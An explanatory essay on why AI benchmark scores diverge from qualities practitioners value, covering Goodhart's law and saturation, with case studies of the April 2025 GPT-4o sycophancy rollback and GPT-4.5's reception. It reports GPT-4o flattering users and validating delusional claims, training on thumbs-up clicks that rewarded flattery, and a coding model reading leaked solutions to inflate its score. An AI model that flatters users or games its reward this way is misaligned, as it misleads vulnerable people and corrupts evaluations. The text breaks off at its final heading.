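# When benchmarks miss what practitioners value in AI systems

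## How a benchmark score and the quality of a model come apart

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. GSM8K, one of the best known, consists of grade-school math word problems. A model's score is the share of problems for which its final answer exactly matches the answer key. Developers usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model, often for a dozen or more benchmarks. Companies rely on these scores to choose a model, and researchers and regulators rely on them to judge how far the technology has come.

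A GSM8K score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people care about, which here is the ability to reason through a problem in several steps. Other proxies include A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users and compare their behavior or ratings, and market signals, which are evidence of quality inferred from usage, retention, price or revenue. When a task has no single right answer, such as writing an essay or a legal memo, graders can use a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted. Developers increasingly leave the grading to an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the output of other models.

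Practitioners, meaning people who use a model for real work and can assess the result, often report that a model is better or worse than its scores suggest. They are sometimes wrong, but sometimes they have noticed a quality that no one has tested yet. A score can fail to reflect a quality for two fairly separate reasons. The test may have missed part of the quality from the start, or it may have tracked the quality well enough until people began to optimize for the test.

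### What a test measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The task can be a poor sample of the phenomenon even when the metric marks every answer correctly. Problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators, use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

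Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to read 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% relied at least partly on an LLM judge. 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. A benchmark may still be good even if nobody has checked its validity.

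A model's score also depends on how the test is run. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, got different scores from the same models under different conditions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, changing the scaffold (the software that runs the model and supplies its tools) changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, differences often larger than the gaps between rival models.

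### Choosing by score

Suppose a model's value to its users is the sum of the quality that a benchmark measures and the quality that it misses. Model A has 80 points of measured quality and 60 of unmeasured quality, while Model B has 85 and 40. B scores five points higher on the benchmark, but A is more valuable to users, with a total of 140 points to B's 125. This happens even though the benchmark measures its part perfectly. Someone who worked with both models for a week would probably come to prefer A, but might have trouble saying why.

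A developer might train 20 versions of a model and release the one with the highest score. Let score and value each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let them be jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, so that both follow bell curves and average value rises in a straight line with score. A model with score *s* then has an expected value of 0.6 × *s*. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the released model has an expected score of 1.87 but an expected value of 0.6 × 1.87, or 1.12.

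The top-scoring of 20 versions is less valuable than its score suggests, but still much better than a version picked at random, which has an average value of 0. Choosing from more versions also helps, with diminishing returns. With 100 versions, the top score averages 2.51 and the value of that model averages 1.50. That value is 0.38 higher than with 20 versions, but the gap between score and value grows from 0.75 to 1.00.

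If developers then optimize for the benchmark until the correlation falls to 0.2, the top scorer of 20 still stands 1.87 standard deviations above the mean in score, but its expected value is only 0.37 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that it is worse than the average candidate rises from about 8% to about 35%. The table of scores looks the same as before, so detecting the change would require some other evidence of value.

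According to Goodhart's law, a proxy becomes less reliable once people select or optimize for it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, made the narrower claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

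- In regressional Goodhart, whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. A team that releases the best of 20 versions on a 500-question test is partly choosing the version that got lucky on those questions.
- In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A program that predicts human ratings may be accurate on ordinary answers and badly wrong on the strange ones that a model produces after long training against it.
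- In causal Goodhart, somebody acts on the proxy, or on something connected with it, in a way that does not carry through to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length: informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but training a model to write at length produces longer answers that are no better.
- In adversarial Goodhart, another party with goals of its own exploits the proxy. A developer that wants the publicity of first place can train its model on the benchmark's questions.

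The fall from 1.87 in score to 1.12 in value is regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant regard as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to drafting a basketball team on height alone, and treats it as the easiest variant to handle because one can discount the proxy for its known error. Discounting gives a more accurate estimate of the winner's quality, but if every candidate's score is equally noisy, the same candidate still ranks first. The drop in correlation from 0.6 to 0.2 is a different problem, and usually involves causal or adversarial Goodhart, since developers have changed what a high score means.

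The example assumes a bell curve, which makes the problem look milder than it might be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that Goodhart's law is very weak when the discrepancy between measure and goal is normally distributed. If the discrepancy has a sufficiently heavy tail, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, measure and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, where a higher score tends to mean less of what one wanted. Benchmarks occasionally produce such errors. IQuest-Coder, a coding model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder, the test environment apparently still contained the later history of each software project, including the repairs. The model read the solutions there, so anyone choosing by score that week would have chosen it because its score was inflated.

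### The lag between noticing and measuring

Tests for a quality tend to appear after people have started to care about it. Suppose a coding assistant rewrites half a file when the user asked for a one-line change. Users notice first because they have to undo the damage, but at this stage a colleague may dismiss each complaint as a matter of taste. Once someone names the behavior, people can collect cases and argue about whether two complaints are about the same fault. Someone then has to write tasks and a scoring rule to test for it. This takes time and money, and the result usually captures only part of what users meant. It is useful as a benchmark only if current models score differently on it.

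Once the benchmark is public, developers work to raise their scores on it, and they are good at this. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard". Raising a score is expensive, but how to do it is much clearer than how to build a meaningful benchmark at the frontier. Part of the rise in scores will be real improvement (the assistants do leave more of the file alone), and part will be due to Goodhart's law. Eventually the benchmark saturates, meaning the best models score too close together, or too near the maximum, to be told apart. By then, users are complaining about something the benchmark doesn't test.

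In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks drawn from developers' reports and the research literature. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get *R*. Their saturation index, exp(−*R*²), runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the gap is small relative to its standard error. On a test of 10,000 questions, the index is about 0.02 if the best model gets 90% right and the fifth-best gets 80%. If the fifth-best gets 88%, the index is about 0.82, which they class as "high".

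By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks from the past two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant.

In the second example, a two-point gap on 10,000 questions is far too large to be chance. The index treats it as noise because Akhtar and colleagues count a test as having only the square root of its number of questions, so 10,000 count as 100. They did this to stop a few giant benchmarks from dominating the results. When they used the full number, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category of saturation. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends partly on how the index is defined, and the ordering of benchmarks from less to more saturated is more reliable. Their finding that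 larger tests saturate less needs similar care, because the formula includes the number of questions, and a larger number lowers the index by itself.

They also looked for features that might protect a benchmark from saturation. Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice. Hidden test questions, which many people assume are the remedy, showed no advantage either, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had them, far too few to settle the matter. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, but the curation categories differed in age to begin with, so this is suggestive at best.

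Saturation can also reflect success, since the best models may all score near the maximum on a valid test because they have mastered the task. The index cannot distinguish mastery from other causes of bunched scores, such as faults in the test. Akhtar and colleagues mention SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI retired in 2026, as a test in which some checks reject correct repairs.

### What scores are still good for

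Many machine-learning researchers know about all of these defects and still use benchmarks every day. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo thinks that these researchers and the critics are arguing about different uses of the same number. A team building a model wants to know whether last week's change helped, while a hospital deciding whether to rely on the finished system needs to know whether it is good enough. A score can show the team that the model is improving without showing the hospital that it is ready. Program evaluators have had terms for these two uses since 1967, when Michael Scriven distinguished formative evaluation, which helps improve something during development, from summative evaluation, which judges the result.

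In Koyejo's account the damage comes when someone carries a number from the first use over to the second without new evidence. The costs of error differ as well. A team that follows a misleading score wastes a training run, and the loss is its own. When a system passes a bar that it should have failed, the loss usually falls on people who had no say in the measurement. (Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, is also a co-author of the saturation study.)

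His best evidence is an experiment with image classifiers. For almost a decade, researchers had tuned their models against the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. If Goodhart's law had applied fully, the later models would have improved on those particular images without getting better at recognizing things. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a new test. They collected 10,000 new images from the same source and a similar period, paid workers to select them under the original instructions, and ran old and new models on them.

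On the new test, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%. Yet the ranking barely changed, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If a decade of tuning had improved only scores on the old test, one would expect those gains to shrink on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and showed that a small change in image selection could erase the drop. When they kept only the images that workers had selected most often, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test.

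This is strong evidence that a heavily used benchmark can keep ranking models in roughly the right order, but it has limits. The models ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy, a range wide enough that the ranking was hard to change. People choose among the models near the top, and there the order did change somewhat, with the first-placed model dropping to third and the fourth rising to first. The experiment also replaced one sample of images with another of the same kind. In the example of models A and B, it confirmed that 85 beats 80 but did not test the 60 and the 40. Koyejo grants that contamination, saturation or training aimed at the test could still upset a ranking that survived the change of images.

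A defender of benchmarks can reply that models like A and B are rare because abilities tend to rise together, and there is good support for this. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, correlated almost as strongly as pairs from the same category (0.68 against 0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which looks for the few weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation, to many models' scores on many benchmarks. One component captured about half of the variance, with positive weights on the benchmarks that dominate it. A second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. This shared factor is also the idea behind the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale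 so that models can still be compared after any single benchmark has saturated.

If one general ability drives performance nearly everywhere, untested qualities probably depend on it too, and the model with the top benchmark score will usually be a good choice even for work that no benchmark covers. I suspect many buyers reason this way, and it is a sensible first guess.

The correlations are less reassuring for a buyer choosing among the newest models, which were released around the same time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that both cover a long period. If the two measures are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.73 across all models falls to about 0.34 among models whose scores have only a third of the full spread.

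It is also unclear why the common factor exists. The Claudiness essay describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. But in the contingent world, developers may neglect a quality that has no test and no strong demand, and a high general factor would not imply that a model has it. The essay finds a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component. Models score high on this component when they are good at operating software but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw this pattern said it was Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

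*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same kind of agreement more critically. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept agree more than benchmarks that claim to measure different ones. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks of the same concept often agreed no more than the others. This is consistent with a general ability, but it also means that the scores do not separate the concepts the benchmarks are named after, and that a release table with nineteen benchmarks contains far fewer than nineteen independent pieces of evidence. In some cases, a shared format such as multiple choice predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. Safety benchmarks, by contrast, often agreed only weakly even when they claimed to measure the same concept. The accuracy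 score of BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks.

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews conducted in September 2024 with 19 people in research, product development and policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. In academic research, a better score was often enough to count a method as a success, and one interviewee said that a paper which failed to beat the benchmark would not get published. For people in product and policy, a bad score could stop a release (one interviewee called it a "hammer blow"), but a good score was rarely enough to justify one. A software developer said he had never seen anyone decide a launch on a benchmark. An engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is a poor guide to which of two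 people is healthier.

When benchmark scores are not enough, some practitioners build private tests from their own tasks. Others rely on vibe-testing, an informal evaluation in which users try their own tasks and judge the answers by their own criteria. One policy researcher valued vibe-testing because a new type of model does not make it obsolete. One company's chief technology officer used no automated evaluation because, he said, the improvements his customers cared about were too subtle for it. His staff assessed the output by hand instead. Nineteen interviews, mostly with men and all in the United States, cannot show how common these habits are, and people may have described their decisions as more careful than they were.

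## GPT-4o, April 2025: testers' doubts against good test results

OpenAI has staff try out each new model by hand before release. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well on benchmarks and in an A/B test, but some expert testers had doubts about it. OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it four days later because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right.

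Much of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, a few days after the rollback. More comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### The checks before launch

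OpenAI put each update through four kinds of check.

- Offline evaluations test a model on stored sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The April results generally looked good, including those on behavior.
- In expert testing, experienced staff spend a lot of time talking to the model. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks". The testers know the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, but they also rely on taste. Some of them said that the April update "felt" slightly off.
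- Safety evaluations can block a launch. They mostly cover harm that a malicious user could do with the model, along with its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The April update passed.
- Small A/B tests track a few users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and tried those on users in the A/B test. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI was therefore choosing the best of several candidates, as in the earlier example of the 20 versions. If users like flattery, picking the version they like best favors the one that flatters most.

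None of the four checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Without one, good offline results were little evidence that the model didn't flatter people.

### Thumbs-up as a reward

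ChatGPT's models go through reinforcement learning late in their training. The model writes answers to a prompt, each answer receives scores based on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may click it when an answer helped them or when it praised them. OpenAI believes this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

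Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but changes that look fine separately can favor flattery when combined. Suppose a frank answer scores 10 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 6 points lower on each of two new signals. If the developer adds only one new signal, the frank answer still scores 4 points higher overall. If the developer adds both, the flattering answer scores 2 points higher.

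OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its report includes no experiment that removes one change at a time. The company also suspected ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that investigated the failure blamed the training for giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

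Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, offers a more technical guess. A standard reward model is trained on pairs of answers in which a person chose one over the other. Thumbs data consists of single answers, so OpenAI probably trained a separate model to predict the clicks, and that model was probably too easy to over-optimize. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. This is always the case with thumbs data, and users, unlike hired raters, gain something from hearing their own work praised.

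The A/B test was much less reassuring than it looked, because thumbs-up clicks were both part of the training reward and one of the test's measures. A model trained to get clicks will tend to get them, so some of the good result was an effect of the training. The test was also a poor guide to how people would feel after months of use. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter statement, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

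### What the testers noticed

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved intelligence and personality, though The Decoder reports that he also admitted it "glazes too much", slang for flattery.

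Complaints began almost at once. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". When another claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", it replied, "That's incredibly powerful," according to Fortune. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday, April 28, it started a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

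According to OpenAI, the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. They sensed a problem but did not identify it. A manager who heard that the model felt slightly off could not tell whether the problem was a verbal tic or a danger to someone in distress, and nobody could quickly write a test for such a vague complaint.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the testers more credit. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. If these accounts are right, some of the people doing the vibe check knew what was wrong before the launch.

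The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the team could have talked about it on Slack without recording it as a formal finding on this update. Both accounts also come from people with something at stake. The company looks better if nobody named the fault in time, and employees recalling a famous failure months later may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. Both accounts support the weaker claim that some testers sensed a fault that the measurements missed.

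The tone that worried some testers may have been a sign of a deeper problem. In a study published in Science in March 2026, researchers at Stanford gave people sycophantic advice in either a warm or a more neutral style. Cinoo Lee, one of its authors, says in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users, says new study* (2026) that the style made no difference, and that what the AI told people about their actions did. OpenAI could have toned down the compliments in April 2025 and still released a model that took the user's side in everything.

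### The hindsight objection

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI also concluded that it had made the wrong decision. But both wrote after the update had failed. If testers raise similar doubts about most updates, and most of those updates turn out fine, then their doubts in April were a poor reason to stop the release.

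Lambert says models that feel weird are common. Many programmers thought Claude 3.7's odd behavior made it worse than its predecessor, but the problems were minor. He adds that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad, and that relying on such judgments "feels risky". In its report, OpenAI does not say how often its testers had doubted an update that proved harmless.

How much testers' unease tells us depends heavily on how often they feel uneasy about sound updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones. If they also feel uneasy about 30% of the sound ones, an update that worries them has a 23% chance of being faulty. If they feel uneasy about only 5% of the sound ones, the chance is 64%. If they feel uneasy about 90% of the sound ones, the chance is 9%, so their unease doesn't help identify faulty updates.

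Even a weak warning can justify a delay. If a bad launch does ten times as much harm as a delay, and the delay is long enough to find the fault, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. In the 23% case, the chance is well above that, although the testers would be wrong about three times out of four. So the April decision to launch looks poor even on fairly pessimistic assumptions about the testers. It would look better if a delay had been unlikely to reveal the fault, which is possible when nobody has a test for it.

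The launch can also be criticized without relying on the testers' doubts. Before April 24, OpenAI could have known that it had no test for a behavior its own rules discouraged, and that its A/B test counted the same clicks it had just used as a reward. Both were reasons to discount the good results, regardless of how the launch turned out.

The testers' vibe check may have missed a milder form of sycophancy a month earlier. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March that staff called GG, but Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Neither OpenAI's report nor the Times investigation mentions any objection to GG from the testers.

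Lambert also suggests that the withdrawn update may have been a far better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case, the A/B test would have been accurate for the average user. But an average can hide serious harm to a small group of users, and OpenAI admits that it had not focused on how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### Tests for sycophancy after the rollback

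OpenAI promised to make sycophancy evaluations part of its release process. It also promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, based on qualitative signals if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The first promise left a public record, but outsiders can hardly check the second, because a personality update that the company blocks will usually stay unknown.

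OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published in August with the next major model, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of prompts that could elicit flattery. Lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before it answers scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

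OpenAI achieved this partly by scoring answers for sycophancy during training and using the score as a reward, so the score is open to Goodhart's law, as the thumbs-up was before it. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical reading of the card, makes this objection. It grants that suppressing obnoxious flattery is a large improvement for now, but warns that in the long run such training could produce subtler flattery that people fail to notice. OpenAI's figures cannot rule this out, because subtler flattery might escape its graders as well.

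Independent tests mostly show that GPT-5 was an improvement. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes a benchmark by the researcher Sam Paech. In 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, one language model plays a trusting, easily influenced user while another responds. GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, scored above 86 points, and one version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its own high score is weaker evidence than the wide spread among the other models' scores.

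*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) instead used human graders, two research assistants who rated conversations from 14 scenarios, again 20 turns each. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Results differed when the researchers tested the models through the API, which software developers use. One API endpoint's behavior reversed between two tests two months apart. A sycophancy score can therefore go out of date even when no new model is announced, and a score from the API may not describe what ChatGPT users get.

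The Science study tested a broader kind of sycophancy, validating whatever a person has done. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the researchers compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single sycophantic exchange made participants up to 28% less willing to apologize or repair a conflict, yet they preferred the sycophantic models.

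This preference means that A/B tests will probably keep favoring flattery, as public votes can favor pleasing answers. Developers also have a commercial reason to accept this. The blogger ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal article on how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on millions of head-to-head user choices a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices gained little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but daily use rose sharply. Some staff warned that relying too much on user choices could make the model unsafe. To Vima's *Ο Sam Altman σπεύδει να διορθώσει την κατεύθυνση της OpenAI* (2025), citing the same article, reports that Altman told employees in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through better use of user signals. He believed the company had by then dealt with the worst effects.

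OpenAI has kept adding tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets in October 2025, including one for emotional reliance, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. A year later, the company had another benchmark that tests whether a chatbot asks the right questions and recognizes urgency, with input from over 80 licensed experts. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* also cites two outside studies. One, involving researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London, found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The other, by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs.

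Complaints about ChatGPT's flattery have continued since these tests. On October 29, 2026, eighteen months after the rollback, OpenAI updated the free version of ChatGPT to make it more concise and cut excessive flattery, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*.

### The protest over GPT-4o's removal

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained to OpenAI that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. The company restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, after what Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* calls overwhelming requests from paying customers. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, later found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

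Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and users protested again. The company told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) that by then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day.

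Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o and used GPT-4o mini to sort them by theme, reason and demand. Many posters valued a way of interacting with the model that they had developed over a long time, and doubted that the replacement was adequate. Because the sample includes only posts with the protest's own hashtag, it shows why people protested but not how many other users agreed.

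Some of what these users missed was probably the warmth and validation that worried the psychiatrists. But OpenAI (2026) says others had asked for more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model. A writer could be right that GPT-4o was better for brainstorming even if GPT-5 was safer for someone in a crisis, and a sycophancy score would not show which model was better for the writer.

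## GPT-4.5: users' praise, benchmark scores and market signals

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update, as a "research preview" for developers and for subscribers to ChatGPT's $200-a-month Pro plan. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI described it as the company's largest and best model for chat. Many early users praised its writing and emotional tone, which the usual benchmarks hardly covered. OpenAI withdrew it from the API less than five months after its release.

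At the time, OpenAI was training larger models on more text to broaden their knowledge. It was also training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4.5 was very large but was not a reasoning model. OpenAI said it felt more natural to talk to, had greater "EQ" (emotional intelligence) and was better at writing and design. As an example, the company showed two replies to a user who was upset about failing a test. GPT-4.5 offered a few sentences of sympathy and asked whether the user wanted to talk or preferred a distraction. The other reply listed six suggestions, including a study plan.

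The benchmark scores were mixed. GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the AIME mathematics problems, compared with 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. It scored 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified to o3-mini's 61.0%, and 71.4% on GPQA to o3-mini's 79.7%. But it beat GPT-4o on all three. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 15% for o3-mini. OpenAI's human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the category.

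GPT-4.5 was also expensive and slow. Developers paid $150 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Willison reports in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* that when he asked it through the API to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the full response took 112 seconds.

### Praise and blind comparisons

Altman described GPT-4.5 as the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person, and warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected early reactions in *On GPT-4.5*. One early tester called it the first model that could actually write. The economist Tyler Cowen said it had made him laugh more that week than any human had. Mowshowitz thought it had better taste than other models, but he couldn't describe the difference precisely or think of a systematic way to test for it.

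Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on software that generates text, thought people were dismissing a real advance. He wants to use language models to support patients, and has repeatedly found that they write things that upset people. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter writes that few people care about benchmarks for emotional sensitivity, which makes the ability look unimportant, so even fewer people want to build them. He had tried to get support for such work and failed. Developers compete instead on mathematics and difficult science questions, which he thinks very few people use language models for.

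Reiter is right that the lack of a benchmark for an ability is no evidence that a model lacks it. His evidence that GPT-4.5 had the ability is weaker, consisting mainly of others' reports that the model did better in some patient-facing applications. Users can also easily misjudge emotional tone, since they may mistake flattery, like that of the April GPT-4o update, for sensitivity.

Nearly everyone who praised GPT-4.5 knew which model they were using, and Altman had told them there was "a magic to it". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had turned to vibe checks because he no longer trusted the available benchmarks. He now feared that vibe checks were misleading too, because they used small samples and left too much room for confirmation bias. One admirer told doubters they would agree if they talked to the model for long enough. That claim can't be disproved, because any remaining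 disagreement can be blamed on not having talked to it for long enough.

Karpathy ran a blind public vote on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five prompts. He planned to reveal which model was which after eight hours, according to Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*. GPT-4.5 won only one of the five votes, according to Investing.com's *GPT-4.5: Next big leap or overpriced mess?*, with 56% for an exchange in which the two models mocked each other. It got 43% for a stand-up routine about OpenAI, 36% for the to-do list of an insecure black hole, and 35% each for a new literary genre and a poem about a retired search engine. The results surprised Karpathy, who had thought GPT-4.5 was much better in subtle ways such as tone.

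Zvi agreed with the public on all but one of the prompts, so he too mostly preferred the older model. He called this "a super disappointing result".

The poll is weaker evidence than the number of voters suggests, because they all judged the same five pairs of answers. If GPT-4.5 were no better than its predecessor and each prompt were a coin toss, it would lose at least four of the five votes about 19% of the time. If it won the vote on 57% of prompts, roughly what OpenAI's testers reported, it would still do this badly about 11% of the time. If it won on 80%, as the more excited testers might have expected, the chance would be under 1%. The poll is therefore strong evidence against a large improvement in writing, but very little evidence against a small one.

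A commenter on Zvi's essay also disputed the comparison itself, arguing that the GPT-4 then on offer had been tuned for speed, price and benchmarks, and that the original, larger GPT-4 would have been a fairer baseline for taste. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap* reports a blind test with the opposite result, in which two of three friends preferred GPT-4.5's poem about a rainy afternoon, but the test was too small to settle much.

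Neither poll tested what Reiter cared about. A model could write worse jokes about black holes and still be better at telling a patient about a test result. That is hard to measure, but someone could have tested it at the launch. The business professor Ethan Mollick similarly complained that OpenAI had missed an opportunity by publishing only the usual coding and test scores. He thought GPT-4.5 was good at critical thinking and coming up with ideas, both of which are measurable.

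### Why OpenAI withdrew it

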